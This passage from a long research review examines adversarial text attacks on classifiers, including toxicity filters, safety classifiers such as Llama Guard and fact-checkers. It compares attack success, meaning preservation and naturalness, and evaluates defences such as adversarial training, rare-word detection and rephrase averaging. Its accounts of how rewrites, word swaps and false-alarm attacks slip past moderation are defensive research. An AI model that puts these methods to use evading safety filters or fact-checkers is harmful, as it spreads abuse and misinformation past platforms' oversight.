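If three people rate a text 1, 2 and 4, the median is 2, the distances are 1, 0 and 2, and δ is 1. The lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1.33. The average across the 315 texts was 0.61, which the paper describes as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and the greatest possible disagreement. A more useful comparison is with chance, since three people who picked ratings at random, in the proportions the workers used overall, would average about 0.70. The workers therefore agreed only a little more than chance would produce about which texts were suspicious. Careless work doesn't seem to be the cause, because three native English speakers whom the researchers recruited separately disagreed slightly more, at 0.65.

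Readers agree so little that one reader's judgment cannot show whether a text will pass as natural. Averages over many readers are more reliable, but they do not show how much individual reactions to the same sentence differ.

### Names, word endings and foreign words

Tonni and colleagues noticed that the most suspicious texts often contained certain kinds of odd wording. They tested three of these kinds in a second paper, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), which applied TextFooler to customer reviews from the website Trustpilot. The attack changed a name in one review, where cables imported "from the us and china" became cables imported "from the us and porcelain". It also created a clashing word form by turning a "technical salesperson" into a "technician salesperson", and replaced "bill" with "lois", the French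 for "laws".

Workers saw 1,800 adversarial reviews beside their originals, with the changed words highlighted, and rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

| Adversarial reviews with | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A changed name | 100 | 3.12 |
| A clashing word form | 598 | 2.84 |
| A foreign word | 22 | 2.78 |
| All adversarial reviews | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, adding about 0.3 to the rating. Together, the three kinds of wording explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. A third of the reviews contained a clashing word form, but the workers rated them no worse than the rest. This doesn't settle the dispute about grammar, because the workers judged how much the text differed from the original, not whether it looked altered.

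Readers' ratings of how suspicious a text looks and how far it departs from the original can differ. The researchers also collected closeness ratings for film reviews from the suspicion study. Workers had rated 21% of TextFooler's versions 4 or 5 for suspicion, but they rated 34% of them 4 or 5 for distance from the original. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.58. Website readers normally see only one version of a post, so they may not suspect anything even when its meaning has clearly changed.

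### Can an attack avoid suspicion?

If a program could predict suspicion, an attack could reject the wording most likely to arouse it, but existing similarity measures don't help much. In the suspicion study, Tonni and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with eleven automatic scores of how closely each text matched its original. The strongest correlation was −0.14, for BLEURT, the score that the BODEGA benchmark uses.

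They did better with a model trained on the ratings. It averages the predictions of a version of BERT that reads the text and a second program that uses 322 numbers, including the share of words changed, the count of grammar errors and a suspicion score from the language model GPT-4. On texts it had not seen in training, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the workers' ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was lower for TextFooler's texts (0.37) and lowest for BAE's (0.15). No model could predict the ratings very accurately, because the workers agreed so little with one another.

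The researchers then required TextFooler to find a version with a predicted suspicion rating below 2.5. They tried this on 61 texts for which TextFooler's usual output had scored above 2.5, and kept 23 pairs for testing. In 18 of the 23, most of the five workers thought the constrained version looked more like human writing. The average suspicion rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26, which is about the average for TextFooler's texts in general.

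One original review contained the phrases "the skirmishes for power" and "artificial suspense". Plain TextFooler changed these to "the intermingled for power" and "synthetic awaited". The constrained version used "the struggles for power" and "synthetic suspense", and all five workers preferred it.

The experiment shows that even a rough prediction can remove some of the worst wording. However, the paper doesn't report how much the constraint lowered TextFooler's overall success rate, and no one checked whether the 23 new versions kept the original label.

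In the Trustpilot study, Tonni and colleagues used simpler constraints that blocked changed names, clashing word forms and foreign words. They generated new versions of the 449 reviews that workers had rated 4 or 5 for distance from the original, then collected new ratings. The rating improved for 247 of them. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because judges often disagree, and a text that gets a very bad rating from one group of workers will tend to get a better one from the next, even if it is unchanged. The study had no group of unchanged texts to measure this effect. The researchers also report that the average for all 1,800 reviews improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but they used the new versions only where their ratings were better, so the average could not have got worse.

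### When people choose the words

The algorithms might produce odd text because they handle English poorly. To test whether people could do better, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) asked 43 paid workers to fool a RoBERTa classifier. The workers changed single words in film reviews and saw the classifier's new score after each attempt. The screen also highlighted the words that most influenced the score.

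The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could make any swaps they liked, but on 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse under the stricter rules. Bad synonym lists are therefore not the only cause of the conflict between success and quality.

The researchers ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews, and other people rated all the results for sentiment and naturalness. The table's fourth column is the product of the second and third. The fifth shows how much naturalness fell on average, on a five-point scale, for successful texts that kept their sentiment. Among these, GeneticAttack's texts were rated slightly more natural than the originals.

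| Who chose the words | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Estimated success with sentiment kept | Fall in naturalness | Queries per successful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 11 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |

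People were worse than every algorithm at preserving sentiment. Among successful attacks, their texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm, but only about 50 human texts were both successful and valid, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People's clearest advantage was that they needed only about 11 queries for a successful text, not counting those the system used to highlight influential words. An attacker who can test a post only a few times might value this more than a high success rate.

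BAE's texts kept their sentiment far more often here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, where readers gave only 55.4% of them the original label. The most likely reason is that BAE changed about 4% of the words in these reviews, many of which were much longer than 50 words, so the rest of the review could still convey the writer's opinion. In one review that called a film one of the "dullest" its writer had ever seen, BAE replaced "dullest" with "liest", which isn't a word. Raters still found the review strongly negative and gave it 3.7 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. A worker's version, which used "simplest" instead and made one other change, scored 4.3.

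Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, looked more closely at the word swaps in texts that kept their sentiment. People's replacements were typically about 1.8 times rarer than the original word, while TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original than those of every algorithm except GeneticAttack. Yet their texts were no more natural than the algorithms'. PSO's texts lost little naturalness, even though its replacements were almost as rare as TextFooler's.

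So rare words can't fully explain why some texts seem odd. The number of swaps also matters. In the first Mozes study, naturalness fell as the share of changed words rose, with a correlation of −0.31. People also replaced emotionally loaded words more often than most of the algorithms did. That may be why so many of their other texts lost the original sentiment, although the follow-up study didn't examine those texts.

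### Readers who know what to look for

In both suspicion studies, the researchers told people that a computer had altered some of the texts. People browsing a website get no such warning, and altered posts are presumably much rarer there. Suppose 1% of the posts in a feed are adversarial and readers suspect posts at the rates in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. In 10,000 posts, they would suspect about 60 of the 100 adversarial ones and 2,100 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about 3% of the suspected posts would be adversarial.

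Real readers would probably suspect fewer posts, both adversarial and unaltered. Tonni and colleagues gave some workers a stronger warning, telling them correctly that most of the texts were altered. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for adversarial texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for unaltered ones. The stronger warning made people more suspicious of both kinds of text but narrowed the gap between them.

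A few odd words are also easier to miss in a long paper than in a 20-word review. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on AI systems that review academic papers, found that human readers had difficulty detecting synonym swaps even when they knew a paper had been attacked and only had to find the altered paragraph. Part of the reason is that academic prose contains plenty of unusual vocabulary, so odd words stand out less.

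Apart from that study, nearly all of this evidence comes from English reviews of films, shops and services. Nobody in these experiments judged abusive or misleading posts in a real feed, where spelling mistakes and slang are common and readers may know the poster. The attacks are also old. Dyrmishi notes in the blog post *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* that the survey predates the surge in large language models, whose fluent text may seem much less suspicious.

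## How usable is adversarial text aimed at toxicity filters, and how does it help defenders?

Most adversarial text made from toxic comments is still toxic, and most of it could pass as ordinary online writing. In samples from a collection of more than 900,000 such texts, people judged 88.53% toxic and 79.63% natural. Defenders can use these texts to test a filter or train a better one. Training on them helps a filter catch more altered texts, but it can also make the filter flag more harmless posts.

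### Building TaeBench

The ratings come from Zhu and colleagues at Amazon, who built TaeBench, a collection of adversarial texts. Generating such texts is slow, and running 20 attack recipes against one classifier took the team about 30 hours. A platform can skip that work by running its own filter on the texts in TaeBench.

The team used offensive tweets and the Jigsaw dataset's toxic comments, as Bespalov and colleagues had. They trained three classifiers as stand-ins for commercial filters and attacked them with 25 recipes for making toxic text pass as harmless. Each recipe was a different combination of edits, limits and search method. Twenty were versions of ToxicTrap, Bespalov and colleagues' attack, which can swap words, change characters or do both. The other five were TextFooler, A2T, PWWS and two attacks that misspell words, DeepWordBug and TextBugger.

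Four automatic steps then reduced the collection. At each stage, people rated a random sample of 200 texts for toxicity and naturalness.

| Step | Texts removed | Texts left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | – | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 461,494 | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar checker | 50,200 | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Naturalness classifier | 23,266 | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
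| Toxicity check | 137,110 | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

TaeBench contains 28% of the raw texts, mainly because 49% of the raw output was duplicates. Many recipes differed only slightly and started from the same comments, so they often produced the same text. The three quality filters then removed 210,576 of the 475,248 distinct texts, or 44%.

The toxicity check was meant to remove texts that were no longer toxic, such as a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle that became praise for "capable geeks". But many of the texts it removed probably were still toxic. It kept a text only if a version of RoBERTa and Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, both classified it as toxic, and Mistral-7B was right only 76% of the time. If the human ratings from before and after the check hold for the whole collection, the check removed about 33,000 harmless texts and 104,000 toxic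 ones. The rated samples are small, but even at the edges of their margins of error, more than half of the removed texts were toxic.

The naturalness classifier removed 2% of the Jigsaw texts that reached it and 32% of the tweets. It is a version of BERT trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, which Zhu and colleagues trained further on 2,370 texts that people had labelled. The altered tweets may read worse, since ToxicTrap changed about 19% of the words in a tweet and only 7% in a Jigsaw comment. The classifier may also reject tweets for their informal English, but the paper doesn't report how the classifier scored unaltered tweets.

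### How many texts were both toxic and natural?

Zhu and colleagues rated toxicity and naturalness separately, so their figures give only a range for the share of raw texts that were both toxic and natural. The share is lowest, at 68.2% (88.53 + 79.63 − 100), if no text failed on both counts, and highest, at 79.6%, if every text that had lost its toxicity was also unnatural. For the filtered collection, the range is 80.2% to 86.0%.

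The benefit of filtering is uncertain because the samples are small. The rise in toxicity is only just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the rise in naturalness could easily be due to chance.

Even the raw texts did far better than altered film reviews. In the reader survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only 12% to 40% of those reviews kept their label and avoided suspicion. The difference is partly due to the raters' instructions. Zhu and colleagues told raters to accept anything a person could plausibly have written, including "internet language" that breaks the rules of school grammar. The instructions gave an example of natural text that used "u" for "you" and dropped letters from other words. Raters who expect that style will forgive many errors that would look odd in a film review.

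A toxic comment also keeps its meaning under attack more easily than a short review does, because it may contain several insults and stay toxic after one is removed. The raters also defined toxicity broadly, counting even a request for advice about sex that wasn't explicit. Finally, the survey's reviews were more heavily altered than these comments.

These ratings therefore show that the texts would fit in on a forum, but not that the attacks left them as natural as before. Zhu and colleagues report no ratings for the unaltered comments, some of which would probably have seemed unnatural too.

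### Testing existing filters

Zhu and colleagues ran TaeBench as a transfer attack on four existing filters. They also ran the recipes in reverse, altering harmless comments until a classifier labelled them toxic. This produced 102,667 texts, but only 4,193 passed filtering. The toxicity check alone rejected 90% of the texts that reached it, which suggests that the recipes had often made the comments actually toxic.

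The table shows the share of toxic texts each filter missed, before and after alteration, and the share of harmless altered Jigsaw comments it flagged.

| Filter | Missed: Jigsaw, unaltered | Missed: Jigsaw, TaeBench | Missed: tweets, unaltered | Missed: tweets, TaeBench | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 8.94% | – | 7.31% | 60.30% |
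| OpenAI text-moderation-007 | 24.10% | 21.68% | 24.86% | 36.41% | 33.40% |
| Detoxify (unbiased version) | 9.14% | 36.20% | 17.84% | 36.13% | 81.27% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 43.83% | 77.22% | 26.78% | 67.37% | 3.49% |

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety rules to chatbots, missed the fewest altered texts but flagged most of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, missed more altered texts but flagged fewer harmless ones. Ranking filters by misses alone would therefore favour one that flags nearly everything.

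OpenAI's filter missed slightly more unaltered Jigsaw comments than altered ones from TaeBench. The two sets contain different comments, so this doesn't mean that the alterations made toxicity easier to detect. TaeBench includes an altered text only if a stand-in classifier labelled the original comment correctly and two other models classified the altered version as toxic. It therefore leaves out much of the subtle abuse that is hardest for filters to detect. A fair test would compare each altered text with its own original.

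Several of these filters are out of date. OpenAI shut down text-moderation-007 on October 27, 2025 and recommends omni-moderation instead, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI's *upgrading the moderation api with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the replacement scored 42% better on an internal test in 40 languages, but the test didn't use altered text. Llama Guard has a successor with 12 billion parameters, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes as a classifier for chatbot prompts and replies. This may partly explain why the earlier version missed so much ordinary rudeness. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old, so none of the miss rates should be read as current.

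### Training on altered text

Adversarial training worked well in the TaeBench experiments, and filtering the training texts made little difference. Zhu and colleagues trained DistilBERT on ordinary Jigsaw comments alone, then on those comments plus either unfiltered or filtered adversarial texts, in equal numbers. The last two rows of the table show training sets that also included harmless altered comments. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

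| Texts added to the training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 56.38% | 81.38% |
| Unfiltered adversarial texts | 16.55% | 76.31% | 79.24% |
| TaeBench | 14.58% | 75.05% | 80.41% |
| TaeBench and harmless altered texts | 12.66% | 65.52% | 81.87% |
| The same, with the harmless texts repeated | 16.29% | 53.02% | 82.04% |

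The unfiltered texts did nearly as well as TaeBench, probably because most already had the right label. Only about one in nine was no longer toxic. A classifier can also still learn from an awkwardly worded training example that a certain insult is toxic.

Training on either set of toxic examples made the classifier flag about 20 percentage points more of the harmless texts. The harmless texts were built to look toxic to a classifier, so the increase would be much smaller on ordinary posts. It still suggests that the classifier had partly learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of toxicity. Repeating the harmless examples during training reduced false alarms to below their starting level, but the classifier then missed a few more toxic texts.

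Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Detoxify. Its miss rate fell from 54.28% to about 23% with either set. False alarms rose from 1.59% to about 23%, then fell to 3.97% after training on the repeated harmless texts. These false-alarm rates appear to come from a much smaller test, because two of them match whole numbers of texts out of 126, the number of harmless altered tweets, but not out of the 1,575 harmless Jigsaw comments.

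OpenAI has also used harmless lookalikes in training. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes sentence templates that become hateful when filled with a demographic group and safe when filled with an object, such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples reduced bias in an earlier version of the model. On a measure of how well the model separated hateful content from other content, its score rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

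TaeBench's training and test texts came from the same 25 recipes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection extends to new attacks. Bespalov and colleagues had tested that with a classifier of offensive tweets. ToxicTrap fooled the original classifier 72% of the time. Training on ToxicTrap's own texts reduced that rate to 11%, while training on texts from five other attacks instead reduced it to 6%. However, the broader training also lowered the average share of each class that the classifier recognised in ordinary tweets from 71% to 64%, a loss that training on ToxicTrap alone didn't cause.

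Training also meant that ToxicTrap's successful attacks had to change more words, about 33% for either retrained classifier compared with 19% before. In a 15-word tweet, that is five words instead of three. An attacker facing a retrained filter therefore succeeds less often and probably produces worse text.

### Can unrealistic examples teach a filter?

If text quality matters so little in training, a defender might save time by using the fastest attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, using misspellings from DeepWordBug, which took about a fifth as long to make as TextFooler's word swaps. They trained DistilBERT on one kind of text or the other, then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS. The table gives the share of offensive-tweet test items that each version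 labelled correctly.

| Training texts | Unaltered tweets | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary, then misspelled | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then word swaps | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |

Training on misspelled texts gave the classifier some protection against word swaps, but against TextFooler it gave only about a quarter as much protection as training on TextFooler's own texts. Using four times as many misspelled texts didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that misspelled texts generally covered a smaller range than word-swapped texts in the classifier's representations of the film reviews and tweets.

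The paper's experiment is better evidence about the kind of edit than about text quality. The paper treats word swaps as realistic and misspellings as unrealistic, partly because LanguageTool flagged 87.4% of DeepWordBug's texts and only 7.31% of TextFooler's. But TextFooler's output often has the wrong meaning or grammar, and people often misspell words. TaeBench's filters kept a mixture of edits and made little difference, whereas replacing word swaps with misspellings removed most of the benefit.

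*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with nine kinds of alteration to Jigsaw comments, including repeated letters, abbreviations and distracting extra text. A classifier trained on one kind did well on that kind but often no better than chance on others. Defenders therefore need varied training texts more than fluent ones.

Extreme examples can also differ from what people actually write. Kang and colleagues tested classifiers on comments that real users had altered, and those trained on 20% to 60% of the artificial data did better than those trained on all of it. The researchers suggest that real alterations are milder, so extra training on severe ones doesn't help.

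### Detecting altered text by its odd wording

Instead of retraining the filter, a platform can add a second program that looks for signs of alteration. Since word-substitution attacks favour rare words, one method, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier becomes less sure of its answer. If f(x) is the classifier's probability for the label it gave the original text, and x′ is the version with common words, FGWS raises an alarm when

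f(x) − f(x′) > γ,

where γ is a cut-off such as 0.05. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was stodgy from start to finish" a 60% chance of being positive. FGWS replaces "stodgy" with "dull", and the chance falls to 10%. The fall of 0.50 is well above the cut-off, so FGWS flags the review.

In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested FGWS and two other detectors on news stories and film reviews, half of them altered by PWWS. The second detector deletes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's output. The third adds a fixed disturbance to the classifier's input and checks whether the label changes, because adversarial texts often lie close to the boundary between two labels. In most tests, FGWS correctly judged whether a text had been altered for 82% to 92% of texts.

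Those averages don't show how many false alarms there were. In eleven of twelve tests, FGWS flagged between about 8% and 24% of unaltered texts, and in the twelfth it flagged about half. On a site with 10,000 ordinary posts a day, even the lowest rate would send about 800 of them to a moderator.

False alarms would probably be more common for people who write in slang, dialect or a second language, although Rusert didn't test such writing. FGWS treats a word as rare if it seldom appears in the classifier's training data. If that data contains little Scottish English, "dreich" counts as rare, however common it is among the people posting. The check on the classifier's score offers some protection, since a rare word doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. A filter that rejects any text with high perplexity or many grammar errors lacks that protection, and would penalise a learner of English for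 the same wrong verb forms that TextFooler produces.

Attackers can also make their text more fluent, which leaves fewer signs for these detectors to find. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that spelling correction and checks for abnormal text work against character changes and rare synonyms, but much less well against common synonyms or a complete rewrite.

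### When the detector becomes the target

Rusert also showed that an attacker can use false alarms to undermine trust in a tampering detector. The RedHerring attack adds words to a text until the detector reports tampering, but keeps the classifier's label correct. After enough alarms about posts that the filter has handled properly, a moderator may start to ignore the detector, or the platform may switch it off.

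On texts that hadn't been altered to fool the classifier, RedHerring reduced the detectors' accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 for each of the others. Short texts were the easiest to use for the attack, which is a concern for social networks, where many posts are short. Three people who could see the classifier's and detector's answers also judged whether an attack was under way. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of PWWS's texts and 41% of RedHerring's. There were only 40 texts of each kind, and the judges often disagreed with one another.

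RedHerring needs the detector's score after every attempt, which a platform has no reason to show its users. The classifier also stays confident in its answer when RedHerring triggers a false alarm, so Rusert tried overruling the alarm whenever that confidence was above about 0.9. On news stories, this raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. Training one of the other detectors on RedHerring texts helped much less, raising its accuracy under a fresh attack by five to nine points but leaving it below 17%.

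### Scoring several versions of a post

Recent defences try to recover a post's meaning instead of looking for odd wording. Chai and colleagues start from the fact that an attacker has to preserve the message. They ask a language model to rephrase the post N times, then average the classifier's scores for the original and all the rephrasings:

average score = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1).

Suppose an altered post scores 0.30 for toxicity, and four rephrasings of it score 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.90. The average of all five scores is 0.72, so a filter that uses the average with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the post. The rephrasings score higher because they replace many of the exact words the attack program chose to fool the classifier.

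Chai and colleagues tested this on hate speech, extremist posts and rumours. The table gives attack success rates on tweets that journalists had labelled as rumours or non-rumours. All the defences protect a BERT classifier except the last, which uses five classifiers.

| Defence | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | TFAdjusted (word swaps) | TREPAT (paraphrases) | ExplainDrive (mixed edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
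| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Detecting and restoring altered text | 31.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| Repair by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Average over rephrasings | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Average over rephrasings, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Both methods that use a language model did much better than adversarial training. Averaging beat a single repair on three of the four attacks, though not on paraphrases. TFAdjusted had a 58.3% success rate against the undefended classifier, far above the 5–15% that Morris and colleagues measured. Either rumours are easier targets or this version of the attack had looser limits.

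The full system, ARHOCD, also learns how much weight to give each classifier's score for each version, and trains the classifiers on adversarial texts. An attack that ARHOCD hadn't seen in training succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.1% against the best rival system after Chai and colleagues had given the rivals several classifiers and similar training. Most of the improvement over a plain classifier therefore seems to come from using many versions and several models rather than from the weighting. The drawback is the extra computation, since the system must rephrase each post several times and run every classifier on every version.

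ContiGuard has a language model write down what an altered post might mean and any clues that it is toxic, then gives the post and these notes to a classifier. Kang and colleagues trained it on the nine kinds of alteration one after another, as if each had just appeared, and kept a few old examples so that it would still recognise the earlier kinds. It labelled 86.5% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 64.7% for Perspective API and 62.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. Neither service was trained on these alterations, so the gap partly reflects ContiGuard's training. Without the language model's notes, ContiGuard's accuracy fell to 82.0%. A version that uses the language model only during training can process about 220 posts a second.

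Another approach is to suppress the parts of the classifier that adversarial text exploits. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) does this with attention heads, which are small components of the network. Of the defences tested, this worked best on Jigsaw comments, while training on extra examples worked better on ToxiGen. But the suppressed heads also help the classifier to recognise ordinary abuse. For one RoBERTa model, suppression lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the model missed about 41 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments.

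## Do large language models remove the trade-off?

Large language models have reduced the trade-off between attack success and grammar, and most of the remaining trade-off is between attack success and preserving meaning. Attacks that use these models can fool a classifier in few queries with mostly grammatical text. But the rewritten text may be harder to read or have a weaker meaning than the original. For example, an insult rewritten politely may no longer be insulting.

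### Whole phrases instead of single words

A word-substitution attack changes one word at a time, so the text has to be acceptable after every change. TREPAT instead asks a language model to rephrase the text, and the model writes whole phrases at once. In their study of TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues give an example that word substitution could hardly produce. The model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". To get from "is resulting in" to "has caused" by single swaps, an attack would have to go through versions like "has resulting in", which a grammar check would reject.

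Grammar errors also accumulate more slowly when a language model rewrites the text than when an attack swaps words separately, because the model chooses each word to fit the words around it. One rewrite can also change several influential words together, so each query tests a larger change.

A fluent paraphrase doesn't necessarily fool the classifier. The attacker still has to try different versions and keep those that lower the classifier's score, which can favour versions that have lost some of the original meaning.

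### Four misinformation tasks with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on classifiers for propaganda, fact-checking, rumours and hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) news. They allowed 50 queries per text, because estimates of how many posts a platform accepts from one user in a day range from 10 to 100. They used OLMo 7B, a small open model from 2024, to rewrite the texts.

The table gives results against BERT classifiers for two of the tasks. BeamAttack is a word-swap attack that develops several altered versions of a text in parallel. Similarity is the BLEURT score, averaged over successful attacks.

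| Attack | Fact-checking: labels changed | Fact-checking: similarity | Hyperpartisan news: labels changed | Hyperpartisan news: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0% | – |
| BeamAttack | 10.1% | 0.90 | 0% | – |
| TREPAT-full (small edits) | 44.4% | 0.82 | 18.5% | 0.94 |
| TREPAT-simple (full rewrites) | 64.4% | 0.73 | 30.0% | 0.90 |

TREPAT's advantage was clearest on the news articles, which averaged 709 words. BERT-Attack normally deletes each word in turn to find the influential ones, so it ran out of queries on every article. When the researchers ordered the words randomly instead, BERT-Attack changed 11% of the labels, so part of TREPAT's lead came from not having to rank the words.

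Full rewrites changed more labels than small edits did, but were less similar to the original text. The gain was especially small relative to the loss on rumours, where full rewrites raised the success rate from 14% to 17% but lowered similarity from 0.87 to 0.69. Attackers who use a language model therefore still have to choose between success and similarity.

TREPAT's lead also depended on the query limit. When the researchers allowed 250 queries per text, BeamAttack got a higher BODEGA score, which combines success with similarity. Like most attacks in this field, TREPAT needs the classifier's score after every query, but ordinary platform users don't see that score.

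### Better on meaning, but hardly more natural

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best word-swap attack for the same task and classifier. They saw 350 pairs and chose which text better kept the original's meaning and which sounded more natural. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT when they had a preference.

| Task | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
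|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.57% | 52.52% |
| Fact-checking | 65.82% | 40.48% |
| Rumours | 69.44% | 51.52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 75.00% | 59.38% |

The preference for TREPAT on meaning is too large in every task to be likely due to chance. None of the four differences in naturalness is large enough to rule out chance, given the number of pairs, which is surprising for an attack built on a language model.

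One reason may be that TREPAT-full cuts the rewrites into pieces and puts only some of them into the original, where they may not fit the surrounding text. One article ended up with "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". TREPAT also repeated information and put phrases in odd places. A word-swap attack that changes one word leaves the rest of a human-written sentence intact, although that one change can badly damage the sentence. In a sentence about the *Guardian* newspaper, BERT-Attack changed "Guardian" to "forward", while TREPAT kept the name and changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data".

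These percentages compare two attacks, so they don't show how often TREPAT's texts kept their meaning. An attack could win three out of four comparisons against a poor rival and still change the meaning of many texts.

### When the language model only fills gaps

BeamAttack shows that using a language model doesn't by itself preserve a text's meaning. Its developers entered the InCrediblAE competition as TextTrojaners, and their texts kept their meaning in only 7 of 100 cases. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version and examines what went wrong.

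BeamAttack replaces words with ones suggested by RoBERTa, which predicts a hidden word from its context, and can also delete words. Without a tight query limit, it changed the label of about 97% of texts across five tasks and three classifiers. The paper's summary reports a success rate above 99%, which is true for many of the tests, but the rate against BERT on rumours was 80%. People checked 100 of the altered texts and found that 63 had changed in meaning and 30 made no sense.

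Many of these changes preserved the grammar. Fazla and colleagues examined 2,130 texts in which BeamAttack had replaced a single word, and in 44% of them every word kept its part of speech. In one claim about the band Rage Against the Machine, "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants", which is grammatical but meaningless. RoBERTa generated replacements without the original word as input, and the search kept whichever one changed the classifier's score most. Fazla and colleagues suggest using a large language model to generate the replacements or filtering them for similarity.

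### Ten queries and a yes-or-no answer

An attacker who never sees a score has a harder task. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack in which the attacker sees only whether a fact-checking system labels a claim true or false, and gets at most ten of these labels per claim. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrites the claim, and a second copy uses the failed attempts to revise the first copy's instructions. A rewrite counts only if it passes two similarity cut-offs and a language model judges it coherent and equivalent to the original.

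On a sample of 500 political claims, CAMOUFLAGE fooled four systems an average of 46.92% of the time. Its success rate was 20% against Sonar, a commercial model with web search from the company Perplexity, 30% and 40% against two academic systems, and 97% against ClaimBuster, one of the earliest automatic fact-checkers. ClaimBuster often replied that it didn't have enough information, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. Without ClaimBuster, the average is 30%.

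Four older attacks, including TextFooler and CLARE, never exceeded a 4% success rate against the other three systems under the same quality checks. But the comparison favours CAMOUFLAGE, which got its answers from the real target. The older attacks need a score, so they had to use a substitute model.

Bethany and colleagues set the similarity cut-offs using three people's judgments of 200 claims rewritten by a language model. Together with the language-model checks, these cut-offs would have blocked every rewrite that the judges rejected. But the cut-offs were chosen using the same 200 claims, so this result doesn't show how well they work on new ones. The judges agreed perfectly on whether the rewrites were coherent, but less well on whether they made the same claim as the original (kappa = 0.61).

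The successful rewrites were more fluent than the originals by the usual measure, perplexity, but harder to read. Average perplexity fell from 207 to between 73 and 111, depending on the target. But the rewrites were 28% to 54% longer, and their average score on a standard 100-point scale of reading ease fell from 64 to about 40, roughly from the level of a 13-year-old to that of a college student.

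The rewrites also contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "reportedly". A hedged claim can be true when the original is false. If a council never raised taxes, "The council raised taxes" is false, but "The council reportedly raised taxes" is true as long as someone reported it. A fact-checker that accepts the second sentence may be right, even though accepting it counts as a successful attack.

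Because the rewrites used harder wording, Bethany and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model simplified each successful rewrite before it reached the fact-checker. This reduced the attack's success rate by 40% to 65%. The rate fell from 20% to 10% against Sonar and from 97% to 58% against ClaimBuster. The protection might not last, because an attacker who knew about this step could look for claims that still succeed after simplification.

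### Twelve rounds against leading models

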